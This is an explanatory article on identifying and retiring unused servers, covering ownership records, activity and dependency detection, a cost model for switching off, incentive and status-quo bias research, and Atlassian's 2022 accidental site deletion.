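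The averages also don't show the effect of losing several people at once. If ten people own 100 servers each, the invented company can expect two or three of those people to be in the same job after five years, but there is a 7% chance that none will be. That chance is higher if a reorganization moves them together. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (Wilson, 2021) describes how Rigby and colleagues (2016) took a method for estimating financial losses and adapted it to staff turnover in software teams. The method can underestimate large losses, so they added a second measure for the worst cases.

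### The IRS departures of 2025

The TIGTA audit that found outdated records of former employees' equipment also examined their access to IRS systems. It appeared on August 24, 2026, and according to MeriTalk it covered about 22,000 employees who left between April and July 2025 and the more than 32,000 IT assets assigned to them. In April 2026, the IRS could not find 594 of those assets, just under 2% of the total, worth $274,822.

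The failures occurred at handoffs between people. IRS policy required departing employees to return equipment but set no deadline. Some managers collected it and never took it to the local IT office, and some local offices never shipped it to a depot. TIGTA noted that employees who kept equipment faced no consequences, because the agency had no policy for recovering the cost. In May 2026 the IRS recorded the 594 items as lost and reported them to TIGTA's investigators as stolen. The investigators would not open a case without proof that managers had tried to contact the former employees.

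Of 52 employees who had left after using their own phones or other devices for work under an IRS programme, 23 still had access to the programme. TIGTA alerted the IRS on October 1, 2025, and the agency removed their access the next day. This was evidently easy to do, but nothing had prompted anyone to do it earlier. All 23 had taken a deferred resignation offer. Such offers let many employees resign with pay until the end of September or later, so a routine that starts when pay stops may have missed them. The IRS provided evidence that none of the 23 had used its network after leaving.

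FedScoop's *IRS still looking for hundreds of IT assets assigned to former employees* (2026) describes the missing equipment as laptops, portable printers and smartphones. The audit shows how handover fails but gives no count of lost servers. Handover may well fail more often for servers. An employee has to return a laptop, so a manager has a reason to ask for it, but a server stays in its rack when its owner leaves, and an exit checklist written for laptops and badges won't mention it.

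The IRS moved its asset-management system to the cloud in November 2024, but the staff who kept the agency's central store of audit records later told the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) that they did not know the system existed.

Handover records were poor in quieter years too. The tax software company Drake Software quotes an estimate from TIGTA's *Improvements in Controls Are Needed for Laptop Computers Recovered When Employees Separate* (2016) that the IRS had inaccurate laptop recovery records for more than 21% of the employees who left in 2014. All the laptops in the auditors' sample had been returned, however.

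### Person, team, post or cost centre

An organization has to decide what to write in the owner field. A named person, whether the owner of a server or the human sponsor of an AI agent, can answer a direct question and feels responsible for the answer. But the chance that this person is still in the same job falls over time, as the table above shows. If the organization names two people and they leave or move independently, the chance that at least one is still in the same job after five years is 42%, compared with 24% for one person. However, the two will usually be on the same team, so one reorganization can remove both.

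When a team owns a server, the server still has an owner after any one member leaves. Team ownership fails when a reorganization dissolves the team, or when each member assumes that another knows the server. Facebook's system also accepts an on-call rotation as owner, which is a group whose members take turns responding to problems. Somebody always answers, but that person may not know what the server is for. One developer in Robillard's study described weekend shifts when customers reported serious faults in products the developer had never worked on.

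Naming a post, such as head of sales operations, keeps authority with whoever holds the job. The record stays formally correct when that person leaves, which can hide that nobody told the new holder about the server. This approach fails outright if the post stays vacant or the company abolishes it.

A cost centre is probably the ownership record that stays accurate longest, because finance needs current codes to charge the bills. But it may not lead to anyone who knows what the server is for. The manager responsible for it may see only one total for hundreds of servers, and if central IT pays for everything, the code leads back to the IT staff who were asking.

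No study appears to have compared the four options, so the choice has to be based on reasoning about how each could fail. A sensible record would name the post with authority to retire the server and a person who knows what it does, with the cost centre as a fallback. The company should check the record whenever either person leaves or changes roles, because some would already be gone by the time of a yearly review. Even a current record won't guarantee a useful answer, because some owners claim to need everything.

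### Rebuilding ownership from traces

When the owner field is empty or wrong, the organization can look for records of people who have worked with the server. Facebook's system, Ownesty, searches logs for signs such as who did administrative work on a database. It suggests an owner and gives its reasons, and people accept or reject the suggestion. Ahlgren and colleagues reported about 10,000 owner changes over four months among roughly 100,000 scheduled data jobs, partly because of a campaign to correct ownership. They did not report how often the suggestions were right. They also warned that some assets have no suitable owner because the best candidates have just left.

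Gilat and colleagues, who work for the security vendor Sola Security, use AI agents for a similar search. Their system first learns what clues an organization leaves, such as server labels that name a code repository. It then follows these clues for each server or other cloud resource through work tickets, code changes and staff directories. If an automated process created the resource, the system looks for the person behind the ticket or code change that triggered the process. It ranks people by how closely they are linked to the resource, so someone who maintains a database ranks above someone who once mentioned it in a ticket.

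They tested it on 100 cloud resources at an organization with 73 people in its directory, where nobody used the standard labels for owner and team. The system found at least one person with a verified link to 99 of the resources, compared with 89 for a general-purpose AI agent that had no preparation. The gap was wider for resources with no owner listed. Together, the two systems found 123 links between these resources and people who worked directly on them. The specialized system found 117 of the links and the general one found 47. The specialized system cost $0.63 per resource, not counting the preparation, so running it on all 1,000 of the invented company's servers would cost about $630.

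The result is promising, but the test was easier than finding the owner of an unused server. The records of cloud activity covered 90 days, the code changes covered two years and the tickets covered two and a half. A server whose project ended four years ago might not appear in any of them. The system also excludes people who have left. That makes sense when someone has to act, but it could leave an old server with no names. An AI model checked the links, and the totals omit people whom neither system found. The person who built a server may also lack the authority to retire it.

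A list of three people who once worked on a server is a much better start than an empty owner field, because one of them may know whom to ask. If none of them does, some organizations shut the server down in a way they can undo and wait for an owner to complain.

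## Checking whether a server is still in use

Owners can be wrong about their servers, and some servers have no owner to ask, so an organization also needs evidence from the machines. But in the Green Grid's survey of December 2009, 35% of IT managers considered a server unused if the owners of its applications said so in a regular poll, according to ENERGY STAR. Another 22% relied on monitoring tools that reported very low use, 9% switched the server off and waited for complaints, and 1% decided a server was unused when nobody complained after an unplanned outage. The remaining third had never tried to identify unused servers.

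Even managers who had looked for unused servers seldom did so regularly. Hawkins (2011), in *Determining the Implication of Unused Servers and How They Can Be Addressed*, reported that four-fifths of data center operators did not look for them as part of their normal operations. Those who did look found that an average of 10% of their servers were unused, compared with Koomey and Taylor's estimate of 25%. The figure may be lower because regular searches reduced the number of unused servers, or because the searches missed many of them.

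Blackburn and Hawkins, who wrote the survey's white paper, *Unused Servers Survey Results Analysis*, both worked for 1E, which sold software for managing server use and stood to gain if operators believed they were neglecting the problem. 1E also commissioned the 2009 survey that put unused servers at one in six, so the two surveys do not confirm each other independently. In the 2009 survey of 100 IT professionals at large companies, 72% relied on processor use to judge how efficient their servers were. The press release, the Alliance to Save Energy's *New Study Shows a Staggering 4.7 Million Servers Globally are Doing Nothing* (2009), warns that a processor is also busy during routine maintenance that has no value to the business.

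### Why a busy server may be unused

In *Identifying Resources for Cloud Garbage Collection*, Shen, Young and colleagues distinguish how busy a machine is from whether anyone needs it. The table follows their distinction, with illustrative examples.

| | Nobody needs it | Somebody needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | An old test server that still runs backups and virus scans | The database behind an online shop |
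| Quiet | An old test server with no such programs | A disaster-recovery server, or one that prepares the year-end accounts |

Companies often install the same programs on every server to make backups, scan for viruses, apply updates and check security settings. These programs can use a lot of processor time, and they keep running after people stop using the server. A disaster-recovery server, kept on standby for events such as a fire or flood, may do almost nothing for years.

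Low processor and memory use is too common to identify the unused machines. In *A Supervised Learning Model for Identifying Inactive VMs*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues (2016) measured 200 virtual machines in a company data center for five business days. About 80% used less than 10% of their processor capacity and less than 20% of their memory. The researchers looked into individual machines and found that people were still using some of them.

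### Processor, network, login and connection data

Processor data shows that a machine is working but not why. It becomes more useful if the monitoring software records each program separately, because staff can then ignore virus scans and updates. Kim and colleagues listed 25 classes of programs that suggest real use, including databases, web servers and programming tools. Even this list can mislead, since a database program keeps running when nobody queries it.

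The result also depends on how a tool summarizes the readings. An average can hide a short burst of important work, while a single virus scan can raise the maximum enough to make an unused server look active. Under the rule in BMC's *Idle VM recommendation*, documentation for a commercial tool, a virtual machine is idle if its processor, network and disk use stay below set thresholds for at least 95% of the period. Over 30 days, the other 5% is 36 hours, so a payroll server that worked hard for 30 hours a month and was quiet otherwise would count as idle. Veeam instead compares each day's maximum use with a threshold and lets the customer choose how many quiet days make a machine idle.

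Network data can show which machines communicate with the server. ENERGY STAR advises staff to ignore incoming traffic from backup servers, antivirus servers and domain controllers, which manage logins across a network. If there is no other traffic, the server is probably unused. This is a better test than the total amount of traffic, because a nightly backup can be larger than everything else a small server sends. But traffic doesn't prove that anyone wants what the server produces. The invented company's sales-report server would keep sending its report every Monday after the last manager stopped reading it.

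Logins are good evidence of use for machines that people work on directly, such as those programmers use to write and test software. They are much weaker evidence for a database or web server, which can serve thousands of people without any of them logging in to the machine. A login also doesn't always mean that a server is in use, since an administrator may log in once a month just to install updates. Login records usually show when someone connected and for how long, but not what they did.

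Connections to other machines are also an imperfect sign of use. Kim and colleagues found that 142 of 472 virtual machines in use, or 30%, had no outside connections. Some of these held everything they needed on one machine. The companion paper, *iCSI* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2017), reports that about 30% of the unused machines did have outside connections. If IBM had flagged every machine without outside connections, it would have flagged about 195 of the 278 unused machines along with the 142 in use, so about 42% of its list would have been wrong.

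Requiring several signs of disuse at once reduces such mistakes but misses most unused machines. IBM's strictest rule flagged a virtual machine only if it had not restarted for six months, ran no significant programs, had no logins for three months and had no outside connections during the study. In a sample of 70 machines, this rule caught only 5–7% of the unused ones.

### How long to watch

A server that runs one short job each quarter looks unused for most of the year. If the company starts monitoring it on a random day, the chance of seeing the job is the monitoring period divided by the time between jobs, up to 100%. With 30 days of monitoring and 91 days between jobs, the chance is about one in three.

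| Observation period | Chance of seeing a monthly job | Chance of seeing a quarterly job | Chance of seeing a yearly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 46% | 15% | 4% |
| 30 days | 99% | 33% | 8% |
| 90 days | 100% | 99% | 25% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| 365 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some commercial tools check a period much shorter than a year. BMC's *Idle VMs page in the vSphere Virtual Machines view* lists machines that have used less than 5% of their processor capacity for at least two weeks. A two-week check would miss 85% of quarterly jobs and 96% of yearly ones, and the machines that run these jobs may be essential.

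The company can improve its chances of catching occasional use by choosing when to check. Accounting work clusters around the ends of months, quarters and financial years, so 30 days that include the end of March are more informative than 30 days from the middle of April. Holidays, however, can make servers in regular use look abandoned. Sangfor, a Chinese cloud company, leaves long public holidays out of its checks (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2023, *A Semi-supervised Learning Based Method for Identifying Idle Virtual Machines*). Its software also discards readings when many machines lose data at once, because a monitoring failure can look like a drop in use.

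Infrequent readings can also miss short jobs. Kim and colleagues recorded running programs and open connections every four hours. A job that takes 20 minutes has a one-in-twelve chance of running during a given reading. If the job and the readings both follow fixed daily schedules, the software could miss the job every day for months.

*CLOUDADV* (2026) reports that the advisory tools from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's AWS still base their recommendations on fixed periods of past use and give engineers no way to provide feedback. An engineer who knows that a server runs a quarterly job therefore can't tell the tool. For a disaster-recovery server, no practical observation period is long enough to show that it is needed, so the company needs a record of what the server is for or a person who knows.

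### Inferring dependencies from network traffic

A server with little activity may also matter because another system relies on it, and records often omit such dependencies. Microsoft ran more than 3,100 business applications on its corporate network in 2008, and most had no documentation of their dependencies, according to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2008) in *Automating Network Application Dependency Discovery*. Barham, Goldszmidt and colleagues (2008) add in *Constellation* that dependencies in large company networks rarely stay the same. Researchers at Microsoft therefore tried to infer dependencies from the timing of network traffic.

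*Towards Highly Reliable Enterprise Network Services Via Inference of Multi-level Dependencies* (Bahl, Chandra and colleagues, 2007) describes Sherlock, a system that infers which services depend on others. It assumes that a computer that needs one service in order to use another tends to contact the two in quick succession. For example, a computer usually asks a name server for a website's network address before opening the site. Sherlock's main purpose was to trace the causes of slow or failed services, but the same information can show what might break if someone removes a server.

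For each pair of services, Sherlock calculates how often a computer contacting the second had contacted the first in the previous 10 milliseconds. If a computer opened a website 200 times and had just contacted the name server 120 of those times, Sherlock would estimate the dependency probability at 120/200, or 0.6. A real dependency can score below 1 because computers store addresses and do not need to look them up every time.

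A computer may contact some services so frequently that it often contacts them just before another service by coincidence. Sherlock estimates the chance of such a coincidence by dividing 10 milliseconds by the average time between contacts with the first service. If the computer contacts the name server once a second, the chance is about 1%, so a score of 0.6 is strong evidence of a real link. Sherlock keeps only the links that score well above chance. It also combines results from similar computers, since one computer may use a service too rarely to give a reliable estimate.

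The 10-millisecond limit is a compromise, because a longer limit picks up more coincidences and a shorter one misses slower services. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a system called Orion, which measures the delays between messages up to three seconds apart and sorts them into 300 intervals of 10 milliseconds. If one service depends on another, many of the delays should be similar, because the computer repeats the same steps each time. Delays between unrelated messages should be spread more evenly. After filtering out random noise, Orion reports a dependency if any interval's count is more than three standard deviations above the average.

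The researchers tested Orion at Microsoft for two weeks in January 2008, using traffic from 2,048 users' computers and two servers. The owners of five applications had documented the real dependencies, so the researchers could count errors. On the same traffic, they also ran Sherlock's method and eXpose, which looks for related traffic within one second. The totals below combine the results for users' computers and servers.

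| Method | Real dependencies found, out of 53 | False dependencies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Orion | 51 | 163 |
| Sherlock, 10 milliseconds | 49 | 597 |
| Sherlock, 100 milliseconds | 50 | 512 |
| eXpose, 1 second | 47 | 4,270 |

Orion did best in the comparison, which its own developers ran. Two of them had also worked on Sherlock, so they had no obvious reason to treat it unfairly. But about three-quarters of the dependencies Orion reported were false. For example, it reported a dependency between messaging and email programs because many people ran them at the same time. It also missed a real dependency between a website and a database, probably because unrelated indexing traffic between the same machines hid the pattern.

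The researchers removed the false links for the users' computers by blocking each of 158 suspected services with a firewall and checking whether the application still worked. They identified the 35 real dependencies in about one working day. They did not try this on the servers, which they did not control.

A false dependency may keep an unused server running, while a missed one may cause an outage. Orion has the most trouble with rarely used servers, whose dependencies are the easiest to overlook. It needed two to nine days and at least 10,000 bursts of traffic to produce stable results, and a rarely used server may not generate that much traffic in a year. Chen and colleagues describe a backup database that administrators reused for something else because nobody had documented its purpose. When the main database failed, the applications that relied on it stopped working. Traffic analysis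 would have had little chance of revealing the link beforehand, because the applications had no reason to contact the backup while the main database worked.

Unused servers can also appear to be in use because they exchange traffic with each other. If the invented company abandons an application that runs on three servers, those servers may keep exchanging data for years because they depend on one another, even though nobody needs any of them.

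### Classifying machines automatically

Shen and colleagues at Cornell and IBM addressed this problem with a tool called Pleco. It treats a server as productive only if a chain of dependencies connects it to a user or an outside application. The three abandoned servers would fail this test if no one else used them. Pleco finds dependencies in login records, application logs, network traffic and configuration files. The configuration files can name a standby database that has received no traffic.

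Pleco gives more weight to links that appear current, such as a remote session from yesterday, than to a session that has been idle for over a week. It first ignores links that appear inactive and flags any server this cuts off from users as very likely to be unused. It then also ignores the weaker active links to find less certain cases. A second model checks the flagged servers' processor, network and disk use.

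The researchers tested Pleco on 51 virtual machines belonging to eight owners in IBM's research division. It flagged all 18 unused machines, but also seven that were in use. Its high-confidence flags were more accurate, with six out of seven correct. A version based only on resource use missed many unused machines, because backups and similar programs kept them busy.

Kim and colleagues then tried a broader set of signals on 750 virtual machines in IBM's private cloud. They collected data for four weeks and asked the machines' roughly 200 users which ones were active. In a separate sample of 70 machines, none of 27 measurements had a correlation above 0.5 with the users' answers. Some correlations were higher when the researchers sorted the machines by purpose. For data-analysis machines, the number of connections had a correlation of 0.97 with being active, and for programming machines,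 daytime login hours had a correlation of 0.91. These correlations may be too high because the researchers tried many measurements on small groups, with an average of 14 machines for each of the five purposes.

Their model first predicts a machine's purpose from the programs it runs, then uses the signals that suit that purpose to class it as active or inactive. Finally, it reclassifies inactive machines as active if they have connections to active ones. This last step reduced the number of machines in use that were wrongly classed as inactive from 69 to 47. On the same machines, Pleco made 115 such errors and Garbo, another tool based on connections, made 127.

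The papers describe the model as 90% accurate, but this figure is the share of in-use machines that it recognized. The model was worse at finding unused machines. The published error rates imply that it flagged about 225 machines as inactive, of which 47 (about 21%) were in use. It also missed around 100 of the 278 unused machines (36%).

Even these figures depend on the users being right. In Shen and colleagues' smaller test, owners at first gave the wrong answer for nine of the 51 machines. They said eight of the 18 unused machines were in use and made the opposite mistake only once. Several rounds of checking corrected the answers. Kim and colleagues do not describe similar checks, so some of their model's apparent errors may have been the users' mistakes.

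Newer studies report better results, but on an easier task. Yu and colleagues trained a model for Sangfor on processor, memory and disk use, and found that about 95% of the machines it flagged were idle and that it caught 94% of the idle ones. IT staff had decided which machines were idle by looking at their past resource use, and the researchers generated many of the test examples artificially. The results mainly show that software can imitate the staff's judgment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the staff's labels do not really reflect whether anyone was using the machines.

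In one check of nearly 3,000 virtual machines, the model gave 133 at least a 95% probability of being idle. Sangfor's staff reduced the resources of 62.6% of these and shut down or recycled 8.9%. They left 12% alone for specific reasons, such as a machine being new or a software licence depending on its size. For the other 16.5%, they could not confirm whether to act. Reducing a machine's resources doesn't show that nobody needs it, so the check confirmed few machines as unused.

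### Why a good check still gives many false alarms

Suppose the invented company has a check that catches 90% of its 200 unused servers and wrongly flags 5% of the 800 in use. It flags 180 unused servers and 40 in use, so about 18% of the 220 flagged servers are false alarms. This is much higher than the 5% error rate because the company has four times as many servers in use as unused ones.

The proportion of false alarms rises as the company removes its unused servers. The table uses the same error rates and a total of 1,000 servers.

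| Unused servers | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of the list still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 270 | 35 | 11% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 80 | 72 | 46 | 39% |
| 40 | 36 | 48 | 57% |

With 80 unused servers, the company would be in about the same position as the four facilities that Koomey and Taylor measured after a clean-up. Its staff might trust the check because it worked well the first time, but it would now be wrong about two of every five servers it flagged.

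The assumed error rates are also lower than IBM's. If the invented company used a model that caught 64% of unused servers and wrongly flagged 10% of those in use, as in Kim and colleagues' test, it would flag 128 unused servers and 80 in use. About 38% of the flagged servers would be false alarms.

A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same 90% and 5% rates and its errors were independent, the servers flagged by both checks would fall from 220 to 164, of which only two would be in use. But a second measure of activity wouldn't be independent. A disaster-recovery server does little until it is needed, so it has both low processor use and little network traffic, and both checks would probably flag it.

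Asking owners is a more independent check, but owners tend to err in favour of keeping servers. If the invented company's owners made mistakes at the same rates as those in Shen and colleagues' test, they would give up only one of the 40 servers in use, but they would also keep about 80 of the 180 unused ones. The test had only eight owners, so these rates are very uncertain. Those owners found it helpful to see which programs and connections Pleco had found on their machines, so an email that lists this evidence is likely to get a better answer than one that only asks whether the server is still in use.

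## Deciding to switch it off

After staff have asked the owner and checked for activity, somebody still has to decide whether to switch the server off, usually without proof that it is unused. Many organizations leave it on even though it is probably unused. Sometimes that is the right decision for the company, but often it is right only for the person who makes it.

### When switching off pays

Let *p* be the chance that somebody still needs the server and *L* the loss if the company switches it off and somebody does. Let *C* be the cost of keeping it, and *H* the expected harm from keeping it, such as a break-in through a machine that nobody updates. The company should switch the server off when:

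*p* × *L* < *C* + *H*

*C* and *H* should cover the whole time the server would otherwise stay on. Heslin reports an Uptime Institute estimate from around 2009 that removing one rack unit of servers (the height of the thinnest standard machine) saves $500 a year in energy, $500 in operating system licences and $1,500 in hardware maintenance. Over four years, that comes to $10,000. If switching off a needed server would cause an outage costing the invented company $250,000, and the company ignores *H*, it breaks even when *p* is 10,000 / 250,000, or 4%.

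In the earlier example, 18% of the servers that a single check flagged were still in use. Switching off a flagged server would have an expected cost of about $45,000, more than four times the saving, so even staff who are neither fearful nor lazy should leave it on until they know more.

Switching off every flagged server becomes worthwhile after a second, independent check. That check left 164 servers flagged, of which only two were in use, so *p* was about 1.2%. If the company switched off all 164, it would save $1.62 million over four years on the 162 unused servers and lose $500,000 in two outages.

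Uptime's estimate may be too generous, because the companies that entered its contest for removing servers reported much smaller savings. The table uses totals from Heslin and, for Barclays in 2013, from Mission Critical. It keeps the invented $250,000 outage and the four-year period.

| | Servers removed | Reported saving | Saving per server | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime estimate, about 2009 | – | – | $2,500 | 4.0% |
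| McKesson, 2012 | 586 | $734,550 | $1,253 | 2.0% |
| Barclays, 2012 | 5,515 | $4.2 million | $762 | 1.2% |
| Barclays, 2013 | 9,124 | $5.8 million | $636 | 1.0% |
| AOL, 2012 | 8,253 | almost $3 million | about $360 | 0.6% |
| Sun Life, 2012 | 387 | $105,600 | $273 | 0.4% |

These figures are rough. The table treats every total as one year's saving, although McKesson and AOL do not specify the period. AOL's total also includes money from selling old equipment. Barclays counted power and maintenance but apparently no licences. Even with another $500 a year for licences, its 2013 saving would be less than half of Uptime's estimate. At the savings Barclays reported for 2013, two checks would not quite be enough to justify switching off the 164 servers.

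The loss from switching off a server by mistake probably varies far more between servers than the cost of keeping them. If losing the weekly sales report would cost the invented company only $2,000 in total, it should retire that server even if a manager still reads the report, because running it for four more years would cost more. Losing a server that takes customers' orders could cost millions. A single break-even figure for the whole company is therefore a poor guide, and staff should at least sort the flagged servers by what would happen if they switched each one off by mistake.

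*H* is the hardest term to estimate and the easiest to leave out. Suppose an unused server has a 1% chance each year of letting in an intruder who does $500,000 of damage. That risk adds an expected $20,000 over four years, twice Uptime's figure for the cost of keeping the server, and raises the break-even *p* from 4% to 12%.

Leaving a needed server on doesn't remove the risk of losing it. Paul Nally, a director at Barclays, told Uptime's 2013 symposium that the short-term risk is somebody flipping the wrong switch and causing an outage, which he said had happened at the bank. The long-term risk, he said, is that a machine left alone for five or six years will eventually die, and by then nobody will be able to recover it.

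His point changes the calculation. Suppose a forgotten but needed server has a 30% chance of failing within four years, and that the outage would then cost $400,000 because nobody knows how to rebuild it. Keeping the server now costs $10,000 plus *p* × $120,000, while switching it off still costs *p* × $250,000. The break-even *p* rises to 10,000 / 130,000, or 7.7%. A mistaken shutdown happens on a day the company chooses, while staff are watching and the machine still works.

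### Who pays and who takes the blame

The rule assumes that one party bears all the costs. In most companies, the IT staff who could switch the server off don't pay for its electricity or share in the savings, a situation economists call a split incentive. According to Mission Critical, Uptime tracked for several years who paid data centers' power bills, and 80% of the time it was facilities managers or the corporate real estate department.

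Suppose that an administrator at the invented company would lose a $5,000 bonus if she caused an outage, and that she values the praise for removing a server at $10. Her break-even *p* is 10 / 5,000, or 0.2%, compared with the company's 4%. When *p* is between 0.2% and 4%, switching the server off benefits the company on average but leaves her worse off.

The 164 servers fall in that range. If each has a 1.2% chance of being needed, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is needed is 87%. By Uptime's cost estimate, the company can expect a net gain of $1.12 million from switching them all off, but the administrator will probably have to explain an outage.

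Switching off a server also takes work. Rocco Alonzi of Sun Life told Heslin that the task can feel overwhelming even to someone who is certain that nobody needs the server. He concluded that decommissioning takes so many steps that leaving the server on is much easier for everyone.

Ken Brill, who founded the Uptime Institute, used to warn that "Nobody gets promoted for going around in the data center and unplugging servers." A manager can easily see an outage and trace it to whoever caused it, but the saving from switching off a server shows up, if at all, as a slightly smaller electricity bill in another department.

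Lawrence (2014), an analyst at 451 Research, argues in *Automating the zombie roundup* that facilities teams gain the most from removing unused servers but have limited visibility of them and limited responsibility for them. He adds that companies renting space in shared data centers also keep unused servers, and that their finance departments pay for them without understanding why anyone needs the service.

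Owners typically say they need their servers when someone asks about usage, according to Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015), a case study of the company's own IT department. Microsoft describes some of these cases as "asset hoarding" and warns staff to scrutinize requests for exceptions in case owners exaggerate their needs. It does not report how often owners do this.

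Keeping an unused server can make sense for its owner. Microsoft notes that deploying a server took days in its own data centers, compared with minutes in Azure, its cloud. An owner who gives up a machine and later needs another has to wait for it, and may have to argue for the budget again. If another department pays to run the machine, keeping it as a spare costs the owner nothing. The owners in Shen and colleagues' test who wrongly claimed to be using their machines may have reasoned this way, though some could have been mistaken.

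Some companies have changed how employees weigh these risks. Nally advised getting senior managers to explicitly accept the risk of an outage, so that it no longer falls on the person who switches off a server. He also found that executives had little interest in server retirement itself, so his team told them what 5,000 servers cost in dollars instead of quoting kilowatts. By 2013, Barclays had a central program covering every part of the bank, and Nally said that internal customers had seen the cost benefits they wanted.

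At Sun Life, Alonzi promised that his data center team would do all the work that remained after a server was switched off, including reclaiming its addresses and storage connections. The team also gave the finance department enough detail to pass the savings on to the business unit that had been paying for the server.

Both companies removed many servers. Barclays removed 5,515 in 2012 and 9,124 in 2013, but it also credits its growing use of private cloud technology, which let it replace physical machines. Both companies were winners or finalists in Uptime's contest, so companies that tried the same things and failed would not appear in these accounts.

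### Experiments on doing nothing

Psychologists have found that people often prefer to leave things as they are, even when a change costs nothing and nobody would blame them for it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students questionnaires about hypothetical decisions. In one question, students chose how to invest an inheritance, with options such as a moderate-risk company and government bonds. Some read that the inheritance was cash. Others read that it was already invested in one of the options and that the taxes and fees for switching were insignificant.

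Students chose an option more often when it was the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser illustrate the size of the effect with an election. If two candidates would split the vote evenly with no incumbent, the same bias would give an incumbent 59% of the vote. With four equal candidates, the incumbent would get 38.5% and each challenger 20.5%. The bias was weaker when people strongly preferred another option.

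Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online with two groups of just over 300 Americans, after registering their plans. They found good support for the bias in the questions about a safety budget, investments and a choice of academic job, but little or none in the fourth, about the color of a car the participant had ordered. The participant could change the color simply by telling the dealer, and the result was certain. Xiao and colleagues suggest that in the other questions people may have assumed drawbacks and uncertainties that the text did not mention. If so, some of the apparent bias is ordinary caution, which the switch-off rule already allows for.

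Omission bias is a related tendency to treat causing harm as worse than letting it happen. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe their earlier experiment on vaccination. Participants imagined that a child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Someone who cared only about the child's survival should accept any vaccine risk below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9 in 10,000. The average limit in this group was about 5, and some would accept no risk at all.

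A manager who treated outages in the same way would accept only half the risk that the costs justify when switching off a server. The invented company's break-even *p* would fall from 4% to 2%. That would matter for some servers, but the administrator's incentives had a much larger effect, lowering *p* to 0.2%. Both results depend on invented figures, and people may not think about a server outage the way they think about a child's death.

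Keeping a server running preserves the status quo and requires no action, so either bias could contribute. *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), an earlier paper by Ritov and Baron, separated the two with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still preferred to do nothing and accept the change. Baron and Ritov's later experiments did find some attachment to the status quo itself. But if the preference for inaction is stronger, people might fairly readily let a server go when it would shut down unless they intervened.

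Critics doubt that omission bias is general. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, challenged the research on vaccines, partly because participants had to balance small numerical risks when researchers could simply have asked whether they would vaccinate. Tests in other settings are therefore useful. One of the best known involves a tennis player who hopes that his opponent will fall ill. In one version he recommends a salad dressing that he knows will make the opponent sick, and in another he stays silent while the opponent orders it. Of 33 participants, 10 judged the recommendation worse and the other 23 saw no difference.

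In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated this test with 313 Americans, showing each person only one version so that nobody could compare them. Participants judged harm through action to be more immoral than harm through inaction, by a little under half a standard deviation, and held the person more responsible for it. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), which pools 21 samples from 13 articles, found a similar average effect, 0.45 standard deviations. The plausible range is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there are some signs that studies finding no effect went unpublished.

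The pooled effect was stronger when people judged others than when they made decisions themselves. This suggests that a manager's tendency to blame an administrator for switching off a server may matter more than the administrator's own reluctance to do it.

### Inaction as a way to avoid blame

In *The Omission Strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) tested whether people do nothing to escape punishment. They recruited 225 people online for a game in which one player had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If time ran out, the first player got 85 cents and the other got nothing, so waiting left both worse off than taking 90 cents.

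When nobody could punish the taker, 28% of takers let the time run out. That share rose to 51% when a third player could deduct up to 30 cents from the taker. In a second experiment, which also let takers split the dollar equally, the threat of punishment raised the share from 21% to 49%. In follow-up versions, takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by actively choosing it. Few chose it, and the threat of punishment made no significant difference.

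The takers who waited made the slightly more profitable choice, even though waiting destroyed 15 cents of the dollar. In the first experiment, third players deducted an average of 20.8 cents for taking 90 cents and 14.4 cents for letting the time run out. After these deductions, an active taker would keep an average of 69.2 cents and a passive one 70.6 cents.

The administrator is in a similar position. If her managers blame her more for an outage she causes by switching a server off than for one that follows years of neglect, she is right to take their bias into account and leave the server on, even if she has no such bias herself. Training her to overcome her own biases would therefore not help much, but it might help if senior managers agreed to share the blame, as they did at Barclays.

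The game differs from a data center because its stakes were under a dollar and the takers deliberately enriched themselves at someone else's expense. An administrator who causes an outage has usually made an honest mistake, and colleagues may judge her more kindly.

Regret is a weaker explanation. Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought people might avoid change because they expect to regret a bad outcome more if they caused it. In one of Baron and Ritov's experiments, 42 of 62 students thought an investor who missed a larger profit by doing nothing would feel better than one who missed it by switching shares. But in Jamison and colleagues' moral scenarios, participants associated somewhat more regret with inaction. Which choice an administrator expects to regret more could depend on whether she sees the decision as an investment or as a duty to other people.

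None of these experiments involved servers, and costs and incentives can explain most of the reluctance. When a single weak check is the only evidence, the company should leave the server on. When *p* is 1% or 2%, the administrator has good personal reasons to do the same. Fear would be the better explanation if a manager refused to switch off a server despite paying for it, answering for its outages and knowing that *p* was far below the break-even point. No published study appears to have looked for such managers.

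### What happened at Atlassian

People who fear removing old systems can point to real disasters. On April 5, 2022, the software company Atlassian tried to delete an old application and instead deleted the entire sites of 775 customers. Some of them could not use Atlassian products, such as the project-tracking tool Jira, for up to 14 days.

Atlassian (2022) explains in its post-incident review that the application, an asset-management tool called Insight, was redundant because Atlassian had built Insight's functions into another product. The old version needed to be removed from customers' sites. The team that requested the deletion was supposed to supply the identifier of the application on each site, but it supplied the identifiers of the sites themselves. The deletion software accepted both kinds of identifier and gave no warning about whether it was about to delete an application or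 a whole site.

Atlassian's engineers reviewed the script, checking how it called the deletion software but not the list of identifiers. They also tested it in a separate environment, where those identifiers did not exist. A first run on 30 real sites went well because its list dated from before the mix-up. The second run deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script had used a standard procedure, and the company first learned of the problem from a customer's support request.

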